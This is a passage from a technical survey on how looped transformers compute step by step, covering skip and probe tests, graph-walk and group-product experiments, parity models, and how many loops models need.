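Leaving out a loop to see whether the answer changes, or comparing each loop with the next, can test for separate steps only while the state is still changing.

Two imaginary models with eight loops each are given the three-hop walk from D to C on the five-node ring. One reaches B, E and C in its first three loops. The other reaches C in the first loop and stays there. By loop 4, each has reached a fixed point h*, where F(h*, input) = h*.

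Skipping loops 6 and 7 changes neither model's answer, because the state that enters loop 8 is still h*. Comparing the states after loops 5 and 6 is no more informative, since both are h* and their similarity is exactly 1.

A subtler test compares the Jacobians of different loops. A loop's Jacobian is the table of derivatives showing how each number in the block's output responds to a small change in each number of its input. It depends on the weights, the prompt and the state where it is computed. Since these are all the same at every late loop, the Jacobians are the same too.

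The model that worked step by step and the model that went straight to the answer thus pass every test in the same way, because any finished computation would give these results, whatever the earlier loops did.

Real models only come close to a fixed point, but the argument mostly still holds. Suppose that one more loop would move the state by a small distance ε, and that the block at least halves the distance between nearby states. Then the following loops move the state by at most ε/2, ε/4 and so on. Any number of extra loops moves it less than 2ε in total, so leaving some of them out can hardly matter. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. They add that small movements don't prove that a block shrinks distances, and that the argument doesn't cover models whose states never settle.

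They first encountered the problem in 64 small looped models, each trained on either parity or adding 1 to a binary number. The models differed in input injection, position information, loop schedule and random seed. All 64 had perfect accuracy at the lengths they were trained on. On longer inputs, their accuracy ranged from 0 to 100 percent, and even runs that differed only in the seed ranged from 10 to 95 percent. If late-loop tests could be used to learn anything about a model's method, the test results should have distinguished between these models.

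Zhang and colleagues could run the skip test, which leaves out a single loop, on 50 of the models, and none of them failed an example it had solved with all its loops. Jacobians of neighbouring loops were closely aligned in every model, at 0.85 to 0.99. No measure of similarity between loops had a rank correlation with generalization above 0.32 in absolute value.

The fixed-point argument fully explains the skip test but explains state similarity less well. Average similarity between neighbouring loops ranged from 0.59 to 0.94, whereas it would be 1 at a true fixed point. These averages presumably include early loops in which the state was still changing.

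A better skip test leaves out one, two or four consecutive loops, starting at each possible loop, and compares the results with the convergence time. If the early loops do separate work, the answer should stay the same only when the skipped loops come after that work is finished.

### Do early-loop measures predict generalization?

Zhang and colleagues then compared the two kinds of measure on three sets of 16 models, with only the random seed differing within each set. They took every measurement on inputs of up to 32 positions and tested how well it predicted accuracy on inputs of 64 and 128 positions. The tasks were to compute running products of rearrangements of four objects (the group S4), running products of even rearrangements of five objects (A5), and parity. The table gives the rank correlation for each measure; a dash marks a measure that was undefined or did not vary.

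| Measure | S4, few loops | A5, one loop per position | Parity, loops in proportion to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier speed | .87 | – | .38 |
| Share of the input solved within the loop budget | .83 | .90 | .58 |
| Similarity of successive states | −.02 | −.77 | .01 |
| Alignment of successive Jacobians | −.61 | −.79 | .11 |
| Same end state from different starting states | .31 | −.66 | .21 |

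The S4 column has the strongest evidence for early-loop measures. Models whose frontier advanced faster generalized better, while the similarity of successive states was unrelated to generalization.

The other columns are less clear. With only 16 models, a correlation weaker than about .5 could easily be due to chance, so only one of the parity figures is usable. For A5, most training runs never got past the second position, so the .90 correlation mostly reflects models that failed at 32 positions also failing at 64.

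The late-loop measures are sometimes informative too. In A5, similarity between successive states separated runs that were still computing from runs that had collapsed. In S4, higher Jacobian alignment predicted worse generalization, as models whose loops became alike early did worse. Still, the best predictor in every column is an early-loop measure, and the early-loop measures are easier to interpret.

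### Testing a probe on other loops

One can also apply a probe trained after one loop to the state after another, without retraining it. On the ring, one could train a probe to read the third node after loop 3 and apply it after loop 5. If it returns the fifth node, the model keeps its current position in one place and overwrites it, as in the pointer table. If it returns the third node, the old value has stayed where it was. If it returns nothing useful, the two loops may store nodes in different formats. The logit lens is a test of this kind because it uses the same output head at every loop.

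Kirin tried this on a 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro model that had been trained further with reinforcement learning. The probes had to pick the best of several finished answers to a question, using states averaged over all tokens. Chance was 0.28. Probes trained and tested on the same loop scored 0.40 to 0.43 on the first loop, 0.56 to 0.58 on the second and 0.60 to 0.63 on the third.

Probes trained on loops 2 and 3 worked on loop 4 with no measurable loss. Probes trained on loop 1 scored 0.11 to 0.21 lower on loop 4 than a probe trained there. When Kirin first posted the paper in July 2026, this gap seemed to show that the first loop stored the information in a different form, and the earlier versions concluded that it did.

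The November 2026 version reversed that conclusion after Kirin moved the probes in the other direction. A probe trained on loop 4 read loop 1 about as well as a probe trained there. The differences of −0.021 at layer 16 and +0.009 at layer 24 were too small to distinguish from zero, and only layer 8 showed a modest loss, of 0.045. If the formats were unrelated, the loop-4 probe should have dropped to chance. The likelier explanation is that the first loop holds the same information faintly, so training a probe on it gives only a rough estimate of where that information is.

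Comparing the probes' weights would not have revealed this. At layer 8, the weights of the loop-1 and loop-4 probes had a cosine similarity of only 0.27, which could equally well reflect a different format or a noisy estimate. Probes should therefore be transferred between loops in both directions. Kirin notes that changes in the scale of the states between loops could produce the same asymmetry, and ran the reverse test on only one of the four Ouro models in the study. The probe also predicted the quality of an answer, which is not a quantity that any reference algorithm computes, so the result concerns how Ouro stores information across loops and does not show which steps it takes.

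## Walks on graphs: does each loop take one step?

Allen-Zhu (2025) designed the ring puzzle in *Physics of Language Models* to test how many steps a language model can take without writing any of them down. The rings had up to 375 nodes for queries of up to eight hops, and up to 125 nodes for queries of up to 16 hops. Sesodia and colleagues shrank the ring to 16 nodes, with queries of one to 15 hops, and trained small models on it from scratch.

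### Training on answers alone

The five queries in a prompt all ask for the same number of hops, but their start nodes are drawn independently. During training, only the final node of each walk is scored. Training begins with short walks and adds longer ones over the first 30,000 of 100,000 training steps, a schedule that Sesodia and colleagues call a hop curriculum.

This setup makes step-by-step solutions somewhat easier to learn. The third node of an eight-hop walk is never a target for that query, but it is the right answer to a three-hop query from the same start. The model had to learn three-hop queries first. Sesodia and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary pretraining provides neither a correct node at every step nor practice at every walk length. They don't claim that a model would learn to walk the ring in steps without those two conditions.

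### Which models solve the puzzle

The models varied in block size and number of loops, which gave effective depths from 2 to 32 layers. A model counted as solving the task if it scored at least 80 percent at every walk length. Shallow models failed whatever their design. Among the deeper ones, the amount of weight sharing determined which succeeded, and none with fewer than three loops did.

Looped and untied models differed most at 32 effective layers. A four-layer block with eight loops solved the task in all five training runs, and so did an eight-layer block with four loops. The untied 32-layer model, trained the same way, failed in all five. It answered 7 to 17 percent of four-hop queries correctly, compared with 6 percent for random guessing. Its training loss had almost stopped falling by the end of the curriculum, so a somewhat longer run would probably have failed too.

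At a lower learning rate, the untied 32-layer model did train successfully in four runs out of five. An untied stack can therefore represent a solution, and the advantage of looping is that training finds one more easily. The size of that advantage is uncertain, because Sesodia and colleagues tried several learning rates for only two designs, this model and the four-layer block with eight loops.

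The looped model's perfect score is based on an 80 percent threshold for the last of five queries, when the correct answers to the first four are already in the prompt. A model can copy one of those answers if the start node repeats, but copying alone would score about 36 percent. On the first query, where there is no earlier answer to copy, one of the five successful runs answered only 65 percent of four-hop walks correctly, while the other four answered all of them correctly. Repeating a run with the same random seed on another type of GPU also sometimes changed the longest walk the model could solve.

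The evidence is much weaker on rings of 32 nodes, where the looped model's lead comes from a single run. Of its three runs, one solved walks of up to six hops, one solved only one-hop walks, and one solved none. The untied 32-layer model solved only one-hop walks in each of its three runs. These runs used a low learning rate, which makes the comparison fairer to the untied model.

### One run, layer by layer

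The next table shows results for the first of the five looped runs on a four-hop query. For each node, it compares the onset (the first layer at which a probe can read the node) with the prediction of one hop per loop. Layers 1 to 4 belong to loop 1, layers 5 to 8 to loop 2, and so on.

| Node | Onset | Loop in which it appears | Loop predicted at one hop per loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hop 1 | layer 8 | 2 | 1 |
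| Hop 2 | layer 11 | 3 | 2 |
| Hop 3 | layer 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Hop 4 (answer) | layer 16 | 4 | 4 |

The model takes two loops to complete the first hop, one to complete the second, and completes the last two hops together in loop 4. It is one hop behind a walk of one hop per loop after each of the first three loops, then catches up in the fourth. Checking only when the answer appears would miss this difference.

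The slow start may be preparation. Before the block can follow a link, attention has to bring both ends of that link together at some position in the prompt. The probes read only the position where the model is about to answer, so they can't confirm this.

In all five runs, the first hop became readable in loop 2. Of the four runs that answered every first query correctly, the fastest reached the answer by loop 4 and the slowest by loop 7. Nodes became readable in the order of the walk in every run, but in the run with 65 percent accuracy, the third node never reached the threshold and the answer appeared only in loop 8.

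The model can keep this pace without the learned vector that marks the loop number. Sesodia and colleagues removed the vector and retrained the model. Three of four runs still solved the task, and in those three every node became readable in order, on both four-hop and eight-hop walks. The hidden state alone must therefore carry enough information to determine what the block does next.

### Sixteen, eight and four loops

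To test whether each loop takes one hop, Sesodia and colleagues gave eight-hop queries to models with more than eight loops, exactly eight, and fewer than eight. Every model has 32 effective layers, so models with more loops have smaller blocks. The researchers plotted only runs that answered at least 95 percent of these queries correctly, which left three, three and two of the five runs in these three groups, respectively.

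| Layers in block × loops | How the walk proceeds | When the answer becomes readable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 16 | about one hop per loop in two runs; most nodes never readable in the third | by loop 12 in the first two runs, by loop 10 in the third |
| 4 × 8 | two loops for the first hop, then roughly one hop per loop, with two hops in one of the later loops | by loop 8 |
| 8 × 4 | several hops per loop | after loop 4 |

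With 16 loops, the model reaches the answer early and then stops advancing. No node beyond the answer becomes readable in the remaining loops, so the model uses the hop count in the query to stop the walk. With four loops, one hop per loop would cover only half the walk, and the model instead makes several hops in a single loop.

Sesodia and colleagues conclude that a looped model usually takes about one hop per loop when its budget allows and more when it doesn't. The layer counts suggest another explanation, that all the models need a similar number of layers per hop, and the number of hops in a loop depends mostly on how many layers the loop contains. Eight hops take up to 24 layers in the model with 16 loops and up to 32 in the other two, which is three or four layers per hop. The four-hop walk in the earlier table used 16 layers, again four per hop. The experiment can't separate the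 two explanations because block size and loop count always change together. Probing the same block after training it with different budgets would separate them.

Longer walks take more loops. Sesodia and colleagues used a 12-hop walk to check one run for the shorter backward route. In that 16-loop run, all 12 forward nodes were clearly readable, with peak selectivities between 0.92 and 0.96. The first node peaked late, at loop 7, while the second peaked at loop 4 and the twelfth at loop 16. A constant-depth shortcut would have needed no more loops for 12 hops than for eight.

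Probes for the three nodes on the backward route reached a selectivity of only 0.29, and they could have done so even if the model never computed that route. If a state encodes many of the forward nodes, a probe can rule those out as backward nodes. With most of the ring eliminated, it will guess the rest correctly more often than chance.

### The untied model walks late

When the untied model is graded only on its answers during training, it solves the puzzle only at the lower learning rate, so a fair comparison needs looped models trained at that rate too. Sesodia and colleagues probed three runs of each model on four-hop walks. The table gives the layer, out of 32, at which each node first becomes readable.

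| Model | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, first run | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Looped, second run | 8 | 13 | 20 | 24 |
| Looped, third run | 7 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Untied, first run | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Untied, second run | 17 | 25 | 29 | 30 |
| Untied, third run | 25 | 28 | 32 | 31 |

All six runs answer at least 98 percent of the queries correctly. The looped models start the walk by layer 8 and finish it between layers 16 and 24. The untied models do almost all of the walk from layer 25 on.

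Looping spreads the walk over the depth of the network, but the order of the nodes doesn't distinguish looped runs from untied ones. Two of the untied runs also pass through the nodes in sequence, and in the third only the last two nodes are out of order, by a single layer. So finding the nodes in order in a looped model isn't evidence that looping caused the order.

In the first run of the untied models, the last three nodes appear within three layers, so a hop can take very little depth. A four-layer block should therefore have room for more than one hop per loop, as the models with eight-layer blocks also suggest. The looped models' slower pace must have another cause, perhaps that they have to use the same weights for every stage of the walk.

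It isn't known what the untied models do in their first 24 layers. They could be collecting information at the positions of the links, which the probes don't read, or holding the nodes in a form that a linear probe can't recover. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026, *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*) found a similar contrast for single facts stored in the weights, which become readable near the end of untied models but earlier in looped ones. They also found that when looped models follow a chain of stored facts, they reach the intermediate entities in order.

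### A correct answer without a readable walk

The third run with 16 loops doesn't fit the pattern. It answers 99 percent of first queries on eight-hop walks correctly, yet hops 2 to 7 never become readable. By the definitions used so far, it seems to use a shortcut.

On four-hop walks, the logit lens shows that the output head in the same run never settles on the second or third node. After loop 13, it gives the second node, the third node and the answer a probability of 0.28 each. The answer's probability reaches 0.91 only after loop 16. In another run of the same design, however, the head predicts the second node, the third node and the answer in turn.

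The odd run evidently narrows the ring down to a few nodes on the forward path before identifying the answer. This matches none of the algorithms in the prediction tables. A pure shortcut shouldn't favour the second and third nodes, and a backward walk would favour nodes on the other side of the ring. However, Sesodia and colleagues checked for backward nodes on a different run, so a backward walk is still possible here, though unlikely.

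The lens follows the walk in only one run per budget, and those three runs show its pace:

- In a run with eight loops, the head names the node of hop 4 after loop 4, hop 5 after loop 5, and so on. Its probability rises from 0.53 at hop 4 to 1.00 at hop 7.
- In a run with 16 loops, it names hop 6 after loop 8 and hop 7 after loops 10 to 12.
- In a run with four loops, it favours hop 4 after loop 2 and hop 6 after loop 3, though with probabilities of only 0.46 and 0.41.

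The last of these readings is faint, but it helps identify the algorithm. Hop 6 appears after loop 3, which fits a walk of two hops per loop. Pointer doubling would have reached hop 8 by then.

In the remaining runs, the head outputs only the final answer. When the budget is no larger than the number of hops, that answer becomes reliable only after the last loop. Judging by the lens alone, most of these models would seem to do nothing until the end and then produce the answer all at once.

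### One design, several strides

Wu and colleagues had found that answers to graph walks persisted through extra loops, and they also recorded how their models reached those answers. The models looped a two-layer block and answered queries of one to eight hops on ten-node graphs. Only the last loop's output was graded. Twelve runs used eight loops and five used six, and the runs within each group differed only in random seed.

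After each loop, they applied the output head to eight-hop queries from every node of 512 unseen rings and recorded which position along the walk it predicted most often. The table shows how far that position moved in each loop from the second onward. It omits loop 1 because the readout before that loop was always a tie.

| Loop budget | Runs | Nodes moved per loop, from loop 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 1 in every loop |
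| 8 | 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 2, 0, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 1, 1, tie, tie, 1, 1, 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 7, 0, 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 8, 7, 1, 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 2, 8, 0, 7, 1 |

Five of the eight-loop models walk one node at a time and use all eight loops. Two others walk two nodes at a time, reach the end of the walk in loop 5 and stay there. The two groups don't differ in architecture or training, so a researcher who had trained only one model would have reported whichever stride it learned.

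The models that move two nodes per loop also count against the idea that a looped model takes one hop per loop whenever it has enough loops, because they had enough loops to do so. A fixed number of layers per hop doesn't fit the results either, since the same two-layer block makes one hop in some runs and two in others. The number of loops available sets a minimum number of hops per loop, and above that minimum the pace seems to depend partly on chance.

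With six loops, a walk of one node per loop can't cover eight hops. Three of the five models moved two nodes at a time and had a loop to spare. Another started at that speed and then slowed to one node per loop, arriving exactly on time. The fifth jumped around the ring with no obvious pattern. (Moves wrap around after ten nodes, so its move of 8 could equally be two nodes backward.)

The irregular runs are hard to interpret. When the readout jumps seven nodes in one loop, the model may have skipped the nodes in between, or it may have computed them in a form that the output head can't read. Sesodia and colleagues found the second in most of the models they probed. Wu and colleagues point out that a move of zero doesn't mean the loop did nothing. They also note that the table shows the most common readout over 5,120 examples, so individual walks may differ.

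It is unclear why the lens shows the walk so much more often in these models. Their prompts are much shorter, and each node is a single token, while some nodes in the larger ring take two digits. Either difference might matter.

### Judged by the four standards

The next table sorts the runs by the strictest standard each one meets on eight-hop queries. From Sesodia and colleagues, it includes the eight runs they plotted.

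| Standard | Sesodia and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One step per loop | none | 5 of the eight-loop runs |
| A fixed number of steps per loop | 1 four-loop run, on a faint lens reading | 2 eight-loop and 3 six-loop runs, after a first loop of preparation |
| Right order, uneven speed | 6 runs | 3 eight-loop runs and 1 six-loop run |
| Right answers only | 1 sixteen-loop run | 2 eight-loop runs and 1 six-loop run |

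Wu and colleagues' models appear to do better, but their test was easier. The two strictest standards require the same pace at every problem length, and these readouts cover only eight-hop queries. The runs in the top row might take a different number of hops per loop on a five-hop query, as the looped model in the first table did when it fitted two hops into one loop. Another weakness is that the first column leaves out the seven runs that fell short of 95 percent accuracy.

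Most of the runs in both columns visit intermediate nodes in the order of the walk, without any training signal on those nodes for the query at hand. There is also evidence that later loops use these nodes in Sesodia and colleagues' models. When the researchers copied the state from a walk with a different start node into a run, the model usually finished that other walk. Taking one step per loop is much less common. It depends on the random seed as well as the budget, and a model that does it at one walk length may not do it at the next.

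This limits what anyone can predict about extra loops. A model that stays at the answer once it gets there won't walk further just because it runs more loops. If a model's pace is uneven, there is no fixed rate for calculating how many loops a longer walk would need. Sesodia and colleagues did not test their models with more loops than they used in training.

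## Running products, parity and regression

The ring experiments couldn't show whether the number of loops or the size of the block sets a model's pace, because the two always changed together. In the running-product experiments, Zhang and colleagues kept the block the same and changed only the number of loops per position.

### A running product by hand

Three cups stand in the order ABC. Operation *a* swaps the first two cups and operation *b* swaps the last two. The last column of the table shows the running product at each position for the input *a, b, a, b*.

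| Position | Operation | Cups afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | BAC |
| 2 | b | BCA |
| 3 | a | CBA |
| 4 | b | CAB |

The order of the operations matters, since *a* then *b* gives BCA but *b* then *a* gives CAB. The cups end up in one of six orders however long the input is, so the running product is one of six rearrangements. These rearrangements form a group, because doing any two in succession has the same effect as doing one of the six, and each can be undone by one of the six.

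To extend the product by one position, a model must be able to compute the result for every possible pair of rearrangements. Six rearrangements make 36 pairs, and the groups that Zhang and colleagues used are larger.

| Group | Members | Number of members | Pairs to learn | Constant-depth shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | all rearrangements of four objects | 24 | 576 | exists |
| Z60 | numbers 0 to 59, added with the remainder after division by 60 | 60 | 3,600 | exists |
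| A5 | even rearrangements of five objects | 60 | 3,600 | none, if a standard conjecture holds |
| S5 | all rearrangements of five objects | 120 | 14,400 | none, if the same conjecture holds |

### The frontier moves at a steady speed

In every S4 and A5 model that learned the task, the run of correct answers at the start of the sequence grew by a nearly constant number of positions per loop. This number, the speed of the computation frontier, stayed about the same for longer inputs, as expected of a serial pass.

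Models used the serial pass even when it was too slow to finish. Some S4 models were trained with about log₂ n + 3 loops for n positions, which is enough for a parallel scan. For 32 positions, that is eight loops. The 16 small models trained this way still worked serially, at a median of two positions per loop, and at that rate eight loops cover only half the sequence. Adding learned position markers, which would make a scan easier, did not change the method.

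These models had to give the product at every position, which might have encouraged them to work from left to right. But Liang and colleagues scored only the last answer when training their models, and the frontier still advanced by roughly one to two positions per loop in the models that received their input only once.

*Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an even more regular frontier. Each prompt describes a machine with four to eight states. A table gives the next state and an output for each combination of state and input symbol, and the model has to follow the machine through up to 32 symbols. A running product is a machine of this kind, with one state for each member of the group. Models graded only on the last symbol solved position 1 at loop 1, position 2 at loop 2, and so on. However, training included shorter inputs,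 so each position was sometimes the last one and therefore graded.

### The training budget sets the speed

Zhang and colleagues trained small S4 models, each with a two-layer block, on sequences of up to 32 positions, increasing the number of loops in proportion to the length. The last column of the table shows how much of a 64-position sequence the frontier solved when the model had 2.5 times its usual number of loops.

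| Loops for n positions | Speed needed to finish | Runs | Median speed | Share of 64 positions solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.5 | 4 | 0.51 | .55 |
| n | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | .98 |
| n/2 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | .19 |
| n/4 | 4 | 2 | 4.00 | .00 |

The speed matches the minimum needed to finish on time:

speed ≈ training length ÷ training loops

Across 23 models at eight levels of demand, the frontier's speed grew as demand to the power 0.98 ± 0.04, where 1 would be exactly proportional. The block had two layers in every model but handled half a position per loop in some and four in others, so a fixed number of layers per step can't explain the pattern. The models with faster frontiers did badly on longer sequences.

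Under the second schedule, this law's minimum speed of one position per loop is nearly automatic. A 10-position input gets 10 loops, so its last answer has to be ready by loop 10. If the model treats the first 10 positions of a longer input in the same way, their answers must also be ready by then. It is more surprising that the frontier doesn't move faster. Zhang and colleagues didn't look for faster solutions that would be equally easy to train, so they call the law an empirical regularity and don't claim that training prefers the slowest adequate method.

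The ring models of Wu and colleagues may have varied more in speed because they had no such deadlines. Every query got the same number of loops, however short the walk, so the model didn't have to finish a one-hop query in one loop.

Further training can change a model's speed. Zhang and colleagues took S4 models that moved one position per loop and trained them further on the tight budget, which raised their speed to 2.4 positions per loop. Reversing the budget change lowered the speed from 2.4 to 1.2. A5 models sped up from 1.0 to 2.0. All 12 of these runs succeeded, but only 8 of 22 A5 models trained from scratch on one loop per position had learned the task, so finding the serial method is evidently much harder than changing its speed.

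The law holds only over a limited range of demands. A5 models followed it closely at demands of 0.5, 1 and 2, with speeds of 0.48, 1.00 and 1.90, but reached only about 2.5 at a demand of 4. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the larger table of pairs. Parity models never went slower than 1 to 1.5 positions per loop, however many loops they had. Adding bits is simple enough that attention can probably combine several at once, so going slower would save nothing. Z60 models followed the law on loose budgets but no longer showed a frontier on tight ones.

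### Running past the budget

If the frontier advances at a steady speed, a model with too few loops should fail at the late positions and get them right when given more loops. The next table shows the share of correct answers on 32-position inputs, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Usual loops at this length | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4, small | 8 | .38 | .69 | .95 | .97 | .91 | .85 | .78 |
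| Z60, small | 8 | .53 | .75 | .74 | .74 | .45 | .12 | .05 |
| A5, retrained for the tight budget | 8 | .35 | .61 | .76 | .76 | .52 | .26 | .13 |
| S5, medium | 32 | .13 | .26 | .38 | .51 | .78 | .99 | – |

If the frontier moves one position per loop, it passes 8 of the 32 positions (.25) after eight loops and half of them after 16, which is close to the S5 row. In the S4 models it moves about two positions per loop, so they should finish around loop 16, where their accuracy does peak. Extra loops therefore correct answers that the models had not finished computing in the number of loops used in training.

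This suggests measuring the speed v on training lengths and stopping after n/v loops, rounded up. For 48 positions at two positions per loop, this rule gives 24 loops, while the tight training schedule gives only nine. Zhang and colleagues found that, on an S4 model at this length, the rule performed nearly as well as the best loop count and far better than the schedule.

Past the peak, accuracy falls as further loops turn correct answers into wrong ones. The S4 models drop only from .97 to .78 at 48 loops, but the Z60 models lose nearly all their accuracy.

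Zhou and colleagues studied this kind of damage with their machines. Models graded on only the last position were right on every 32-symbol input at loop 32, but on only 60.8 percent one loop later and 22.3 percent at loop 64. Models graded on every position still got 94.3 percent of the final answers right at loop 64. Models graded on a single position chosen at random for each example got 99.8 percent right, so the benefit didn't come from having more graded answers.

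The difference comes from what training requires the model to keep. Position 5 of a 32-symbol input has its answer at loop 5, so if it is graded at loop 32, the model has to keep that answer for 27 more loops. The last position gets its answer just as the model stops, so a model graded only there never has to preserve an answer. At loop 32, these models got the last position right for every input, but they no longer had all the intermediate answers right for any input. Someone who applied the logit lens only at the end would miss that the model had computed all of them.

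Varying the number of loops in training also improves accuracy at later loops. With 32 symbols, accuracy at loop 64 was 30.0 percent when training always used 36 loops and 85.6 percent when it drew the number at random from 32 to 40. The varied training lowered accuracy at loop 36 from 94.0 to 87.3 percent. Even the best models lose accuracy when run for enough loops. Those graded on a random position had all 32 answers right for 96.0 percent of inputs at loop 64, but for only 74.1 percent at loop 96.

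The same explanation would fit the S4 models. They were graded at every position during training but ran for only about eight loops, so they never had to keep an answer stable for 40. In *Rotate the Loop* (2026), models trained on A5 products with randomly drawn loop counts also gained from extra loops. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) gives a more general account and proves how far a trained looped model can go beyond its training depth. In that analysis, the update that spreads information further with each loop also determines when more loops start to hurt.

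A position may have to keep running even after its answer is readable and will stay readable, because later positions depend on its state. Zhou and colleagues froze each position's state at the loop where its answer first appears. Accuracy on the last position fell from 100 percent to between 4 and 6 percent, even in models that retained their answers well. Freezing four loops later did no harm. Stopping each position as soon as its answer appears would therefore break the computation for the positions after it. The n/v rule avoids this by keeping every position running until the frontier reaches the end.

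### The S5 failure

None of the models learned S5 under the standard training schedule, which starts with sequences of up to four positions and doubles the maximum length in stages. S5 and A5 both probably lack a constant-depth shortcut, but some models learned A5 products and kept working at twice the training length. The lack of a shortcut therefore doesn't seem enough to explain the failure on S5.

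Zhang and colleagues traced the failure to a much more basic cause. They trained models on sequences of two operations and counted the training steps needed to get 98 percent of answers right.

| Group | Pairs to learn | Steps, small model | Steps, medium model |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 576 | about 500 | – |
| Z60 | 3,600 | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| A5 | 3,600 | about 4,000 | – |
| S5 | 14,400 | not after 40,000 | 6,500 |

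The small model can't learn the S5 table in the time available. The medium model, which is twice as wide, can learn the table, but it fails when it has to learn the table and chain the results at the same time.

Teaching the medium model the table first fixed the learning failure. It trained on pairs for 20,000 steps before moving on to sequences of up to 4, 8, 16 and finally 32 operations. All ten runs then learned S5, and at twice the training length each got at least 92 percent of sequences right at every position. The measured frontier moved exactly one position per loop, as the law predicts for a budget of one loop per position. A failure to learn therefore needn't mean that looped models can't represent the algorithm, although the results would have seemed to support a theoretical limit if Zhang and colleagues had stopped at the standard schedule.

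### Prefix sums on a public benchmark

A precursor of the frontier appears in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, where Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) published a benchmark for computing the running parity of a string of bits, so 1, 0, 1, 1 becomes 1, 1, 0, 1. They trained looped convolutional networks, in which each layer combines only neighbouring bits, on 32-bit strings. One network, trained with ten loops and tested with 11, worked through a 40-bit string from the beginning and settled the final bits only in the last loop.

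That is about 3.6 bits per loop, near the 3.2 needed for 32 bits in ten loops. But a convolutional network can pass information only a short distance per loop, so it would show a frontier however it was trained. Transformers can send information from any position to any later one, so the same result is more informative in a transformer.

Zhang and colleagues trained four looped transformers on the benchmark, using one loop per bit. All four solved every 32-bit string. The table gives the share of longer strings with every bit correct.

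| Training runs | 64 bits | 128 bits | 256 bits | 512 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 1.00 | .96 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the four identically trained runs extended the method to four times the training length, but the others did not reach twice that length. Models on the tight budget solved nothing beyond 32 bits. That budget allows 12 loops at 512 bits, so a model would have to process about 43 bits per loop. Later versions of the convolutional network do solve 512 bits. Zhang and colleagues think that passing information only between neighbours protects these networks from interference by distant positions.

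### A four-state cycle in a parity model

A serial model needs to remember only one bit between steps to compute a single parity. Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, found that the state of a looped model trained on this task moves through four stages in a fixed order. The model has one layer, receives its input again at every loop, and runs one loop per bit. After training on inputs of at most 21 bits, it was right on every 40-bit test input.

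They found the cycle by asking which training examples had influenced which loops. Training adjusts the weights along the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction of change for each weight. All loops use the same weights, so the gradient for a test input z′ is a sum of separate contributions φ₁, φ₂, … from each loop. The influence of a training example z on loop t is

I(t) = Σ η · ∇loss(z) · φₜ(z′)

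where the sum runs over saved versions of the model during training and η is the learning rate at each. The value is large when training on z changed the weights in a direction that helps loop t on the test input. Adding up the values for all loops gives the example's total influence.

For the input 0101…, this influence and the gap between the scores of the two possible answers both rose and fell every four loops. The hidden state at the answer position also nearly repeated every four loops, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 between states four loops apart. When Kaissis and colleagues sorted the states into four clusters, the model's state moved through them in an almost fixed order.

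They then built a simple substitute for the output head that finds the cluster nearest to the final state and looks up that cluster's parity. They made the lookup table from a few alternating inputs. The substitute was right on all other alternating inputs, including ones longer than any in training, and on about 93 percent of the 40-bit test set.

The perfect score on alternating inputs is weaker evidence than it looks, because the parities of 0, 01, 010 and so on are 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, which repeats every four bits. A counter that ignored the bits and tracked only the loop number modulo four would get every one of these inputs right. The cycle could also come from processing one bit of the repeating input per loop. The test-set result is much better evidence, since a counter would get only about half of irregular 40-bit inputs right. The clusters must carry information about the parity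 by the last loop, but the ordered cycle between them has been shown only for alternating inputs.

### The right answer drifts away from its loop

Wu and colleagues found another pattern that repeats every four loops, this time in three parity models. The models receive the input only at the first loop and were trained on inputs of up to 20 bits, again with one loop per bit. For each input length, Wu and colleagues read the answer after many different numbers of loops and found high accuracy in bands four loops apart. If the models processed exactly one bit per loop, one band would always be at the loop whose number equals the input length.

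Over lengths from 41 to 490, the bands instead moved by these amounts:

| Training run | Drift in loops per 100 tokens | Accuracy at the expected loop, lengths 101–500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 later | 35% |
| 2 | 1.31 later | 44% |
| 3 | 0.96 earlier | 45% |

The drift is hard to notice within the training range, where the third model is off by only about a fifth of a loop at 20 bits. By 200 bits the same drift comes to almost two loops, which is half the distance between bands, so reading at the expected loop would tend to give the wrong parity. This may be why all three accuracies are below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

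Wu and colleagues estimated the drift by fitting a four-loop wave to the accuracies and tracking how the wave shifted with length. They warn that the fit describes when accurate answers appear and doesn't establish that anything in the hidden state oscillates.

The models were also tested with a learned linear correction to the state before each loop from the second onward. In the third model, drift fell to 0.18 loops per 100 tokens, and accuracy rose from 45 to 74 percent on lengths 101 to 500 but fell from 48 to 36 percent on lengths 505 to 1,000. In the second model, drift increased, yet accuracy rose very slightly. Drift therefore accounts for only some of the errors. Even so, a model that matches one step per loop to within about 1 percent can still give wrong answers on long inputs because of the remaining error.

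### Regression before and after the 2023 probes

In linear regression, the intermediate results are estimates that gradually approach the answer. The prompt gives pairs of an input x and a number y, where y = w·x for some hidden weights w. The model has to predict y for a new x. With the example inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the given numbers in a vector y, the least-squares solution is

w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

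Gradient descent reaches the same solution in small steps, without inverting a matrix:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η Xᵀ(Xw(t) − y)

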